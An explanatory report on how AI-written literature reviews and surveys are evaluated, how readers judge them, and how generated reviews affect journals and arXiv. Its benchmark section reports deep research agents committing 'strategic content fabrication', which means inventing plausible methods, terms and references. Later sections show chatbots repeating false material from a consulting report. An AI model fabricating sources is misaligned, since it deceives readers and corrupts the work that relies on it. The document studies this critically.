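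### What the checklists and rubrics found

Systems passed between 45% and 72% of the checklist items on FINDER. To learn why reports failed, the OPPO team used about 1,000 of them to develop a taxonomy of failures called DEFT. Five language models labelled the problems they found. The team merged these labels into 51 concepts and then, with the help of three experts, into 14 kinds of failure.

About 39% of the failures arose when the agent wrote up its results, 33% when it searched for and handled information, and 28% when it interpreted the task and planned the work. The most common kind was "strategic content fabrication" (19%), in which a report contains methods, terms or references that sound professional but have no basis. Gathering too little outside information (16%) and lack of analytical depth (11%) were the next most common. These percentages are shares of all failures, not of reports.

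The team found that fabrication tended to occur with poor retrieval. This suggests that some writing failures begin during retrieval, when an agent finds too little and then fills the gap with plausible material. Fabrication was less strongly associated with repetitive, disorganised writing, so a concise and tidy report is not necessarily less likely to contain it.

A report can also satisfy a checklist and still have serious faults. Moonshot's Kimi K2 passed 67% of the checklist items and Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent 63%. But the team also converted the number of failures E in each stage into a score,

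score = 100 × cos(E/100 × π/2),

where 100 is the number of tasks. For the writing stage, Kimi K2 scored 20.28 and Gemini 89.80. Working backwards, this means 87 writing failures for Kimi K2 and 29 for Gemini. The checklist scores alone would have suggested that Kimi K2 was slightly better.

The systems in DEER did best on presentation. Five deep research agents scored 7.1 to 7.5 out of 10 for format and style, but only 4.2 to 4.8 for fulfilling the request and 4.7 to 5.6 for the soundness of their analysis. Scores for stating scope were particularly low. Reports often failed to say what they covered, what they left out and which assumptions lay behind these choices. Without such a statement, a reader who finds nothing about kidney disease in a review cannot tell whether no evidence exists, the search missed it, or the writer chose to leave it out.

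Web search made the information in reports more reliable but slightly weakened their analysis and how well they fulfilled the request. When Claude Opus 4.5 could search the web, its score for the integrity of its information rose from 2.27 to 6.92, but its scores for fulfilling the request and for analysis each fell by about half a point. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with much smaller losses. Han and colleagues suggest that bringing in many outside sources can blur the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may handle outside sources better.

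### When every survey gets full marks

Scoring systems go out of date as models improve. AutoSurvey, a 2024 system that writes surveys of research fields, came with a widely copied evaluation method in which a language model scores a survey from 1 to 5 for coverage, structure and relevance. *DeepSurvey* repeated this procedure exactly, with the original prompts, on surveys by AutoSurvey and by its own newer system. Both systems got 5 on all three criteria.

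The two systems still differed on other measures. On a stricter ten-point rubric, DeepSurvey scored 8.34 and AutoSurvey 7.96, with a wider gap for depth (7.90 against 7.17). The gap in citations was much larger. Citations supported 63% of the claims they were attached to in DeepSurvey's surveys and 44% in AutoSurvey's. Of the papers DeepSurvey cited, 57% were relevant to the claim, compared with 34% for AutoSurvey. The old scores did not reflect this difference in reliability. The citation results are more convincing than the rubric scores, because DeepSurvey's developers wrote the stricter rubric themselves and designed their system to have the qualities it rewards.

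In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (unrelated to the DeepSurvey system), Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) compared conventional scores with scores for what they call academic value, which has seven criteria, including in-depth comparison of methods, critical analysis and identifying research gaps. They had three systems write surveys using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Most content and outline scores were above 4 out of 5, but most academic value scores were below 4. For in-depth comparison, the generated surveys scored 3.18 to 3.62 and the human ones 4.56.

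Conventional scores also correlated only weakly with academic value. In a sample of 40 generated surveys, the correlation was 0.36 for content quality, 0.24 for outline quality and 0.20 for reference quality. A well-organised survey with relevant references could therefore still fail to explain why methods differ or which problems remain unsolved.

The comparison with human writers favors the humans, because Zhang, Mao and colleagues kept only the human surveys that annotators had scored highly on the same seven criteria, which left 178 of 446 candidates. The human average of about 4.6 to 4.7 therefore excludes the 268 rejected surveys, which might have looked much more like the machine-written ones. The models that wrote the generated surveys are also old, so the results are better evidence about the scoring method than about what current systems can do.

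Showing the judge a good human survey may also help. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyEval*, argue that judges with only a rubric are too lenient towards vague and shallow text, so they gave the judge a human-written survey on the same topic to compare against. In computer science, the seven systems averaged between 2.53 and 4.14 out of 5, and their scores for originality (1.95 to 3.05) were well below those for relevance (3.45 to 5.00). However, the researchers did not run the same judge without the human survey, so the spread in scores may have come from the systems rather than the method. The top-scoring system, ScienceOne, also comes from the institute where one of the researchers works.

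Citation scores need similar caution because their definitions vary. *DeepSurvey* defines citation precision as whether cited papers are relevant to the claims that cite them, while *SurveyEval* defines it as the share of cited papers that also appear in the human survey. Citing a paper that the human reviewer overlooked would lower the *SurveyEval* score, even if that paper was the best source available.

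A survey can also be judged by whether it helps someone do research. The DeepSurvey team asked a coding agent to improve neural networks that solve physics equations, giving it either one survey as its only literature or no survey at all. Across four problems, the average error was 1.5% with DeepSurvey's survey, 6.5% with a highly cited human-written one, 12.9% with none, and 16.3% with a survey by an older system, SurveyForge. On the ten-point rubric, SurveyForge had scored 8.07, only slightly below DeepSurvey's 8.34.

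This is a more demanding test than asking a judge for an opinion, but most of the advantage came from one problem about waves. On two of the four problems, the agent without a survey did better than the agent with DeepSurvey's survey. The researchers ran each condition only three times and reported the best run. The result suggests that a rubric can miss large differences in usefulness, but the experiment is too small to show how often.

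### How far to trust a language model as judge

Most of these tests depend on language-model judges, because experts cannot read thousands of long reports. Han and colleagues tested such judges by having two experts rate each of 45 reports and comparing their ratings with those of five models. They gave the models progressively more help. The table shows each method's average correlation with the experts, how often it ranked a pair of reports in the same order as the experts, and how well the five models agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha).

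| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Same ranking of pairs | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall score | 0.63 | 68% | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions as well | 0.66 | 77% | 0.32 |
| The detailed rubric as well | 0.64 | 76% | 0.33 |
| Expert guidance on the task as well | 0.73 | 84% | 0.55 |
| Two human experts, for comparison | 0.81 | 79% | – |

Adding the detailed rubric did not improve the correlation. The largest gain came from giving the judge a specialist's list of what this particular report should contain. Applying a criterion such as "analyses the evidence critically" requires information about which evidence is missing or doubtful, and the list supplies some of that information.

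Consistent scores are easier to achieve than accurate ones. In *DeepSurvey*, the chosen judge's scores for the same survey varied by only about 0.24% between runs, and about four times as much when it also had to explain its scores. But a judge that always overrates shallow text could be just as consistent. Better evidence of accuracy is that the *DeepSurvey* judge agreed with human experts on pairs of surveys nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.65 against 0.70).

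Judges can also miss faults that are spread across a long text. Fan and colleagues found that a judge reading a complete report often overlooked repetition, so they had it compare paragraphs in pairs, up to about 30 pairs per report. Even after they adjusted their prompts to match experts' scores, the judge's quality scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.72 on a 0-to-4 scale, more than the 0.61 gap in overall quality between the best and worst systems. Averaging over 100 reports removes much of this error, but a score for a single report could easily be misleading.

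The choice of reference can also favour one system. FINDER includes an older set of quality scores that compare each report with one written by Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent. That agent came first on these scores, and the similarity of its reports to the reference may have helped.

Replacing the model with a person still leaves problems, especially if the person gives only an overall preference. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between pairs of AI answers with their ratings on separate criteria. Superficial features explained slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than differences in safety did, and some models that ranked highly still had substantial rates of harmful or inaccurate answers. These results support scoring each criterion separately and fit the evidence that preference models can favour vague answers.

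Judging what matters in a field may be harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, and rose to 68% for revised judgements that researchers were highly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77%.

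The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both did very well on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence of which model is best. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

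Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If these are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A model that does this when judging reviews might rate one that covers every part of a request superficially above one that concentrates on the distinction that matters.

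A model can disagree with experts and still be right, however. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a different kind of research judgement and measured it by its results. Models designed a series of experiments on eight problems in AI development, and a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models may therefore be better at learning from experiments than at predicting which proposals experts will like. No experiment can show which findings a literature review should have included, so specialists' lists of essential points remain the best available standard for now, even though specialists disagree.

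### A check that a non-specialist can do

A reader can apply these methods without software. The following steps take perhaps an hour or two for a short review, plus a few minutes of a specialist's time.

1. List the claims that matter. Start with the conclusions, numbers and recommendations, and write each as a short sentence that includes any conditions the review gives. Cross out those that would be true of almost any treatment or method. If little remains, the review is shallow, however many references it has.

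2. Open the sources of the most important claims. Check that each source exists, then find the passage that supports the claim, in the full text if possible. Note whether the support is full, partial or absent, and look for a source for any striking claim that has none. It is also worth checking some citations at random. If one in ten is bad, a random sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

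3. Look for conditions and disagreements. In each source, find out who or what the researchers studied, for how long and in comparison with what, and read the limitations and the results for subgroups. For the blood-pressure drug, this is where the kidney patients would turn up. Then search for studies that found the opposite. If the review claims a consensus, check whether any of its sources does.

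4. Ask a specialist which points must appear. Do this before the specialist sees the review, because a fluent text can make it harder to notice what is missing. Five to eight specific points are enough, and a useful question is "What would a newcomer get wrong about this?" Count how many the review covers, and give credit only if it states the point itself and not just the general topic. If two specialists give different lists, ask them to discuss the differences, since some may be misunderstandings and others may be real disputes that the review should have mentioned.

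## What readers notice, believe and learn

Most readers notice errors in a review more easily than omissions. An error may contradict something they know or another sentence in the review, and they can look up a number they doubt. A specialist can look for omissions by listing the essential points before reading and comparing the review with that list, but most readers have nothing to compare it with.

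Let E be the set of points that a good review must contain, T the points that a particular review does contain, and K the points that its reader already knows. The omissions this reader can notice are

(E \ T) ∩ K,

which means the essential points that the text lacks and the reader knows. If a review of the blood-pressure drug covers one of eight essential points, a reader who knows one of the other seven can notice a single gap and may think the review nearly complete. For a newcomer K is empty, so no gap is visible at all. People usually turn to reviews for subjects they don't know well, and those who most need a complete review are therefore the least able to tell whether they have one.

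General knowledge helps readers notice some omissions. Anyone who knows how trials work expects a sample size, a comparison group and a duration, and can notice when a summary gives none of them. But that reader would have no reason to suspect that a summary had left out the exception for kidney disease. This is probably why the non-experts in the oculomics test could hardly tell generated reviews from conventional ones.

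### The Dr. Fox lecture

Readers who cannot tell what a text lacks may judge it by how it is presented. The best-known early evidence for this comes from a lecture. In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested the hypothesis that an impressive enough lecture can leave experienced students satisfied that they have learned, even if its content is meaningless. Knight (1977) reprints the hypothesis in *The Dr. Fox Effect*.

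Researchers gave an actor the name Dr. Fox, a distinguished but false biography, and a talk called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The hour-long lecture consisted of double talk, invented words, contradictions, jokes and references to unrelated subjects, and half an hour of discussion followed. The 55 listeners, who included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, rated the talk as clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense (Armstrong, 1980).

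However, the questionnaire made favourable answers easy. An online discussion, *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, lists questions such as whether the speaker seemed interested in the subject and presented the material in an interesting way. A listener could honestly answer yes to both after an hour of nonsense. Some written comments also suggest confusion, such as the complaint that the presentation was "too intellectual". More seriously, the researchers neither tested what the listeners had learned nor asked them how much they thought they had learned. Ware acknowledged this a year later, when he and Williams (1974) reported a better experiment in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*.

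One actor recorded six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. Each covered 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, and the actor delivered each version once with enthusiasm and humour and once without. Where the researchers removed points, they filled the time with unrelated stories, circular remarks and announcements of what the lecture would cover. Each of 207 students watched one lecture, chosen at random, then filled in a rating form and took a 26-question test.

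| Delivery | Points covered | Average test score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive | 26 | 12.5 | 58.0 |
| Expressive | 14 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Expressive | 4 | 9.5 | 53.9 |
| Flat | 26 | 9.5 | 48.7 |
| Flat | 14 | 7.7 | 35.5 |
| Flat | 4 | 8.4 | 34.4 |

With expressive delivery, students' ratings did not differ significantly between the three amounts of content, although their test scores fell as the content was reduced. With flat delivery, they rated the fullest lecture well above the medium one. Expressive delivery thus made the ratings nearly useless as a guide to content. But good presentation can also help people, since expressive delivery went with higher test scores. Students who heard 4 points delivered expressively scored as well as those who heard 26 delivered flatly, possibly because they tried harder on the test, as Ware and Williams note.

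Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new groups of students and asked whether they had learned from it, which the original study had not asked. The students again enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned from it. This rules out the most popular reading of the 1973 result, that a charming speaker can make people think they have learned from a lecture with no content.

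In another experiment, reported in Times Higher Education's *Great lecture*, students rated a fluent lecturer well above a hesitant one but learned hardly any more, and those who had heard the fluent lecturer were disappointed by their test scores. This differs from the Dr. Fox result, but the two may be compatible, because Dr. Fox talked nonsense while the fluent lecturer taught real material. People may notice when there is nothing to learn but misjudge how much they have learned from real material. A shallow review is more like the fluent lecturer's talk than Dr. Fox's, since its statements are coherent and often true.

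### Longer explanations and broader claims

The length of an explanation can affect readers much as the lecturer's charm did. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 adults in the United States a language model's answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions were multiple-choice items from academic subjects and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Only 50% to 63% of them were correct, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

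The AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5, measured how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information the models had about their own reliability.

In a second experiment, with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The median length, depending on the model, was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones. The briefest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words. People trusted long explanations more than short ones (a Bayes factor of 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none), and short explanations more than the briefest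 version. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Most of these people knew little that they could check the explanation against. On the multiple-choice questions, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

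People responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, people's trust followed accuracy more closely. Their own answers did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. The models are old and the texts far shorter than a review, so the numbers may not apply to generated reviews. But the experiment suggests that readers lose a useful cue when a generated review calls a disputed point settled, and non-specialists have few others.

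Peters and colleagues found that lay readers judged generic claims, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", to be more credible and to apply to more people than most scientists did. They also found that language models rate generic claims as more credible than people do.

A scientist may write "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" as shorthand, expecting colleagues to supply the usual limits. A lay reader is more likely to take it at face value. Models often turn quantified results into such claims when they write summaries, so a finding could be broadened twice, once when the model writes the sentence and again when the reader interprets it. The study measured only how readers interpret such claims. It compared groups' judgements and did not follow anyone from a paper through a generated summary to a decision.

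### What people learn from a ready-made answer

Even a summary that omits nothing may teach people less than finding the same information themselves. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). People used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about a topic, then wrote advice on it for a friend (*Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, Science News Explores).

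The ChatGPT users wrote less informative advice. In some of the experiments, both groups received identical facts, one as a summary and the other through web links. The summary readers still gained shallower knowledge, so missing information cannot explain the difference. Melumad and Yun think the cause is effort, since people who search have to open several sources, compare them and combine the results, while summary readers do not.

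According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The evaluators did not know how the writers had learned about the topic.

With more than 10,000 participants, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so a consistent result does not show that the loss was large. The tasks were hypothetical, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* reports that participants received the same pay however good their advice was. People with a personal stake in a question might read a summary more carefully or check its sources. Researchers also read reviews with far more background knowledge than most people bring to an unfamiliar topic.

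Trials of language models in teaching have had better results. *The calculator analogy* summarises four meta-analyses from 2025, in which language model use was, on the whole, associated with moderate to large gains in knowledge and achievement. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* separately pooled 12 studies of personalised learning aids, with 955 participants. The aids raised scores on theoretical knowledge by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94). Results varied so much between studies that a new study's result could plausibly fall anywhere from −0.81 to 1.88, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

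These findings are compatible with Melumad and Yun's. A learning aid can make students work by questioning them and responding to their mistakes, whereas they can read a summary passively. The comparisons differ too, since many of the teaching studies compared a language model with ordinary instruction rather than with a web search.

How engaged students feel is a poor guide to which kind of learning took place. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more engagement but did worse on tests than students who used traditional methods. In a report for Microsoft, Walker and Vorvoreanu (2025) recommend designing AI tools so that students are less likely to overestimate their progress.

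### Complex writing as a sign of good work

Scientists and editors also use style as a shortcut, because they cannot read every paper closely. Mathijs de Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, co-led a study of whether this shortcut still works, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 177,880 preprints from arXiv, 58,958 from bioRxiv and 31,959 from SSRN, all posted between January 2023 and June 2024.

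To identify AI-assisted papers, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They then estimated how much of each new abstract a model had written or altered, and counted the paper as AI-assisted if the share exceeded 10%. They measured the complexity of an abstract by reversing a standard readability score:

complexity = 1.015 × (words / sentences) + 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 206.835.

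An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −29. If a chatbot replaces plain words with longer ones until the average reaches 2.0 syllables, the score rises by 17 points. Getting the same increase from sentence length alone would take about 17 more words per sentence.

The researchers used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for a paper's quality. More complex abstracts were associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers.

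The table shows the size of the reversal as the change in the odds of publication associated with a 20-point rise in complexity. The figures are calculated from the regression coefficients in Kusumegi and colleagues' supplement. The adjusted columns control for a paper's field and the month it was posted. Because the published coefficients are rounded, the figures could be off by about two percentage points.

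| Collection | Other papers | AI-assisted papers | Other papers, adjusted | AI-assisted papers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

Complex writing was never a strong signal. On arXiv, a 20-point rise in complexity would have raised an unassisted paper's chance of publication from 50% to about 52%. After adjustment, the relation among AI-assisted papers is also close to zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant in every version of the analysis, but the evidence that complex writing has stopped being a good sign is stronger than the evidence that it has become a bad one.

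The researchers repeated the test on 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public. Reviewers' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, showed the same pattern, and the effect was again small. A 20-point rise in complexity went with a score 0.06 lower for AI-assisted papers and about 0.1 higher for others.

Vocabulary accounts for most of the reversal, which was only weak in sentence length. The reversal also appeared in promotional language, which made up 1.64% of the words in AI-assisted arXiv abstracts and 0.97% in others, and in the use of "-ing" clauses, which Wikipedia's editors treat as a sign of superficial analysis.

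Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, because good papers can take more than a year to appear and reviewers may penalise prose that sounds like a chatbot. The detector also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, so the AI-assisted group may include disproportionately many careless authors. The reversal could partly reflect that carelessness rather than AI use. De Vaan concludes in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that evaluators have more papers to assess, and that more of the weak ones "look really good on the outside".

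Losing this signal is also fairer in one way, because fluent English has long given native speakers an advantage that has nothing to do with their research. After authors started using language models, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN relative to similar authors who did not use them. The increase was generally largest for researchers with Asian names. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on style may turn to famous names and institutions, which would undo that benefit.

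### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024) that AI tools could lead scientists to think they understand more than they do. Scientists rely on colleagues, books and instruments for much of what they know, and people easily mistake knowledge that is available to them for knowledge they have. Scientists who trust an AI tool because it seems tireless and impartial may make the same mistake with its output.

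Messeri and Crockett describe three such illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists believe they understand something more deeply than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit the tool. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe the tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it. If many scientists rely on similar tools, whole fields could converge on the same questions and methods, and scientists could produce more research but understand less.

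This warning drew on earlier psychology and philosophy of science rather than new experiments. Melumad and Yun's results support one part of it, that ready-made answers leave people with shallower knowledge. They are weaker evidence that people overestimate their understanding, because they rely partly on participants' own reports of having learned less. The undergraduates who felt more engaged but scored worse fit the warning better. None of these experiments compared how much scientists thought they understood after reading a generated review with how much they actually understood.

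Most of the evidence on individual readers associates language models with broader reading. Kusumegi and colleagues used the launch of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023 as a natural experiment, comparing people who reached arXiv through Bing with those who came through Google. After the launch, the Bing users opened books at a 26.3% higher rate and read slightly newer and less-cited work. Authors who adopted language models also cited work that was on average 0.38 years newer and slightly less cited. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) likewise associate language model use with individuals exploring the web more widely.

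Neither result settles whether AI summaries are narrowing the range of questions studied in whole scientific fields, which is still conjecture. If a million readers each discover the same five neglected papers, each person reads more widely without the group doing so. Many of the Bing visits also came from ordinary searches, and readers who find a paper may not understand it. The idea that scientists treat AI summaries as neutral is also conjecture.

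### Readers who would otherwise read nothing

Melumad and Yun compared a summary with a web search, but as Spitale and Germani point out, people without a summary would often read nothing. Suppose that a search would give a person an amount of knowledge D, that a summary gives d, and that without the summary a share q of people would have searched while the rest read nothing. The summary leaves people better informed on average if

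d > q × D.

If a summary gave 70% as much knowledge as a search, it would do more good than harm as long as fewer than 70% of its readers would otherwise have searched. Without a summary, a busy doctor or someone who reads English with difficulty may often read nothing.

This calculation measures how much readers know and leaves out what they do next. A doctor who has read nothing about the blood-pressure drug will probably look it up before prescribing it. One who has read "The drug lowers blood pressure in older adults" may see no need to. The most harmful summaries are therefore those that stop readers from checking a claim they would otherwise have checked, while the most helpful lead them to a source they would not have found on their own.

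*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a compromise in which students use AI to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then use a search engine to verify facts and compare sources. Opening the sources also helps readers find what a summary left out, which questioning a chatbot may not do. A doctor would have to think of kidney disease to ask a chatbot about it, but might come across it by chance in the trial report.

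## Generated reviews in journals, preprint servers and reports

Most readers cannot tell what a review lacks, so they rely on editors and moderators to stop poor ones. That job has become harder because reviews are among the easiest papers to generate. A trial of a blood-pressure drug requires patients and months of measurement, while a review needs only existing papers. Reviews also have long reference lists, which give a model more chances to invent references.

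A fault in a review can also do more damage than the same fault in a single study. People who write guidelines, teach courses or prepare later reviews often start from an existing review to avoid reading a hundred papers. If a review of a drug omits the patients it didn't help, these readers may never open the trial that reported them.

### The path from a weak review to its users

If a generated review fails to mention that a drug does not help patients with kidney disease, a guideline panel might repeat the omission, and a doctor might then prescribe the drug to such a patient. No study described here has followed a generated review through all of these steps. The best-documented case of this kind of spread involves a consulting firm's report.

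*Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation by GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, begins with a blog post on the financial technology site Financial IT that cited a nonexistent 2022 report by the consultancy McKinsey. Six months later, the Canadian arm of Ernst & Young (EY) published a report on fraud in loyalty schemes that contained the same reference, word for word. An article in the *Canberra Times* then referred to EY's report, and more than 60 Australian newspapers carried the article. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity also repeated false material from EY's report. The investigation documents how that report spread, but does not show that the newspapers or chatbots repeated the McKinsey reference itself.

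The consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in October 2025 for a report with errors caused by AI, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references enter published reviews | Documented | The audit by Topaz and colleagues |
| Later writers repeat a source's faults | Documented, but not for a generated review | EY's McKinsey reference; Greenberg's 2009 citation network |
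| AI assistants retrieve and repeat them | Documented for consulting reports | Chatbot answers based on EY's report |
| A government receives them | Documented for a consulting report | Deloitte's refund |
| A guideline panel relies on them | Inferred | How panels use reviews |
| A doctor or official acts on them | Inferred | How people use guidelines and reports |

The two inferred steps matter most for patients and the public. Guideline panels often grade the evidence themselves, which should stop some false claims. Grading helps less with omissions, because a panel that takes its list of trials from a review cannot grade a trial the review left out.

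### The charge that generated surveys are flooding research

Computer scientists usually call a review article a survey. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) compare the growth in surveys to a distributed denial-of-service attack, which sends a website so much traffic that ordinary visitors cannot get through. On this view, even individually harmless surveys do damage in large numbers, because researchers have to read through many near-copies to find a good one. When the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, became popular, more than five surveys of it appeared in about a month.

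The paper also argues that someone who finds ten surveys on a topic may assume that little remains to be studied, particularly if none of them names an open problem. Generated surveys may also cite one another and gain prominence at the expense of better papers. These harms are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

Lin, Shan and colleagues collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with words such as "survey" or "review" in their titles. The number of these papers rose every year, and faster from about 2022. So did their average score from a program that detects AI text. The researchers counted surveys rather than measuring their share of all papers, so the general growth of computer science probably explains part of the rise in their number.

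Scores from two other detectors also rose faster after 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the average rose by 31% on one and 71% on the other. However, these averages had already risen by 23% and 16% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The detectors must therefore have been responding partly to something else, such as changes in topic or style.

Lin, Shan and colleagues suggest several signs that a particular survey is AI-generated, none of which proves much alone. One is a reference list that omits influential papers, cites obscure ones or includes works that do not exist. A non-existent reference is fairly good evidence that someone used a chatbot, but they may have used it only to format the list, as the retracted *PNAS* commentary's authors said they had. Missing or obscure references are weaker evidence, since human reviewers overlook papers too.

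Another sign is overlap. In ten recent surveys on one machine-learning topic, any two shared about 60% to 70% of their references on average. For surveys from before 2022, the figure was below 40%. The researchers also report the Jaccard index, which for two reference lists A and B is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of works in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 100 references have 65 in common, J is 65/135, or 0.48. The index was below 0.3 for the earlier surveys and above 0.5 for the later ones.

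Overlap this high might mean that the authors used the same chatbot, or that the topic was new and had only a few dozen papers to cite, as was presumably true of the Model Context Protocol. Lin, Shan and colleagues accept that overlap is not definitive proof. Treating overlap as a warning sign is also hard to reconcile with the first sign, because a survey could attract suspicion either for citing obscure papers or for citing the same prominent ones as other surveys.

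The last sign is an unoriginal structure. Several suspected AI-written surveys of vision transformers, which are neural networks for images, divided the subject into much the same sections, such as architectures and applications. A good survey might have grouped the methods by how they save computing power. An unoriginal structure is a fair sign of shallow writing, but many human reviewers also borrow the standard divisions of their field. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers judged the structure of papers they already suspected.

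Lin, Shan and colleagues respond to the objection that even basic surveys help newcomers. They argue that anyone can now get a basic overview from a chatbot, so a published survey has to offer more, such as an explanation of why some methods worked. This is their most persuasive point, and it applies equally to a shallow survey that a person wrote unaided. They propose instead a "dynamic live survey", an online document that an AI agent updates within hours of new work appearing and that experts then correct. This would reduce duplication, but experts would have to keep giving their time, and readers could see the agent's mistakes before anyone corrected them.

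### arXiv's rule on unpublished reviews

On 31 October 2025, arXiv restricted review and position papers in its computer science category. Under the practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), authors can submit these papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. A position paper argues for an opinion on a question in the field. Moderators had previously accepted both kinds at their discretion.

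arXiv's explanation, which HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes, was that language models had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those without new results. Its main complaint was that the reviews were shallow. Many were "little more than annotated bibliographies, with no substantial discussion of open research issues", in the words quoted by 404 Media.

arXiv published no figures to support the change. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, therefore tested whether reviews really contained more generated text. They used a language model to sort papers into reviews (including position papers) and others by title and abstract. They then ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on a sample of the abstracts. Pangram had flagged none of the papers they tested from 2020 to 2022. The table gives their estimates for computer science papers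 posted in 2025.

| | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers posted | about 12,000 | about 141,000 |
| Share flagged as generated | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated number generated | 4,783 | 26,801 |

arXiv was right that generated text is more common in reviews, but almost six times as many generated papers were not reviews. By these estimates, removing every review would remove only

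4,783 / (4,783 + 26,801) ≈ 15%

of the generated papers, along with a larger number of reviews that the detector had not flagged. The printed shares and totals do not quite produce the printed counts (they give about 5,200 and 32,900), but the conclusion is the same either way.

A second method, based on how often certain adjectives appear, gave lower shares of 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. The gap also remained when the researchers ran Pangram on full texts. Pangram also flagged the full text of only 57.9% of the computer science papers with flagged abstracts, so many authors seem to have used a model mainly for the abstract.

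The rule also affects some subjects far more than others. Reviews and position papers made up 49.2% of the papers in Computers and Society but 2.4% in Computer Vision. On topics connected with safety research, the share was 59.7%. Authors can still post a review once a journal or conference has accepted it, so Elazar and Antoniak overstate the effect when they say that nearly half of Computers and Society papers "would be censored". But acceptance may take many months, and papers in these subjects often combine an argument, a review and some data, so moderators may disagree about whether one counts as a review.

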